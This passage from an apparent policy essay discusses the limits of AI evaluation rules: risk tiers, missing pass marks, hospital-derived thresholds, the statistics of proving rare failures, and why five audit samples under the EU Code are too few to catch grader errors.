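The best reply to the cost objection is to match the requirements to the stakes. NFHA wants stricter tiers for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, and Rabanser and colleagues want stricter standards for agents that act without human review. This is hard to do for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. People will ask a chatbot about chest pain whether or not its developer tested it for medical advice. The duty to test could fall on the hospital or company that chooses the use, but many will lack the money and access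 to test the model properly.

There are no agreed pass marks, either. The EU Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" but doesn't set a maximum calibration error or a minimum score on paired edits. Any limit in the triage example, such as 60 pairs, can therefore be challenged.

A hospital can derive its limits from its own decisions. If its nurses can check 40 answers in every 100, it can work out how many mistakes would remain and decide whether that is acceptable. The hospital then has a reason for its limit, but this won't produce a common standard, because a hospital with more nurses could accept a worse model. A developer that sets its own limits might choose ones its model already meets. A regulator could set a minimum for each use, though it would first need data on which scores lead to harm.

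Limits borrowed from other industries would be hard to test. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A perfect run on GAIA's 165 tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 1.8%.

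Finally, a mandatory report could be filled in without thinking. A company could complete every entry in the table after choosing an easy target, writing obvious edits and running diagnostic checks too weak to find anything. The most useful defence is to let outsiders see enough material to dispute the report. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

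Five samples are too few to reveal most faults. If a grader misreads 5% of answers, five samples have only a 23% chance of including a misread answer. A reviewer would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and would also need to know the subject well enough to recognise the mistake.
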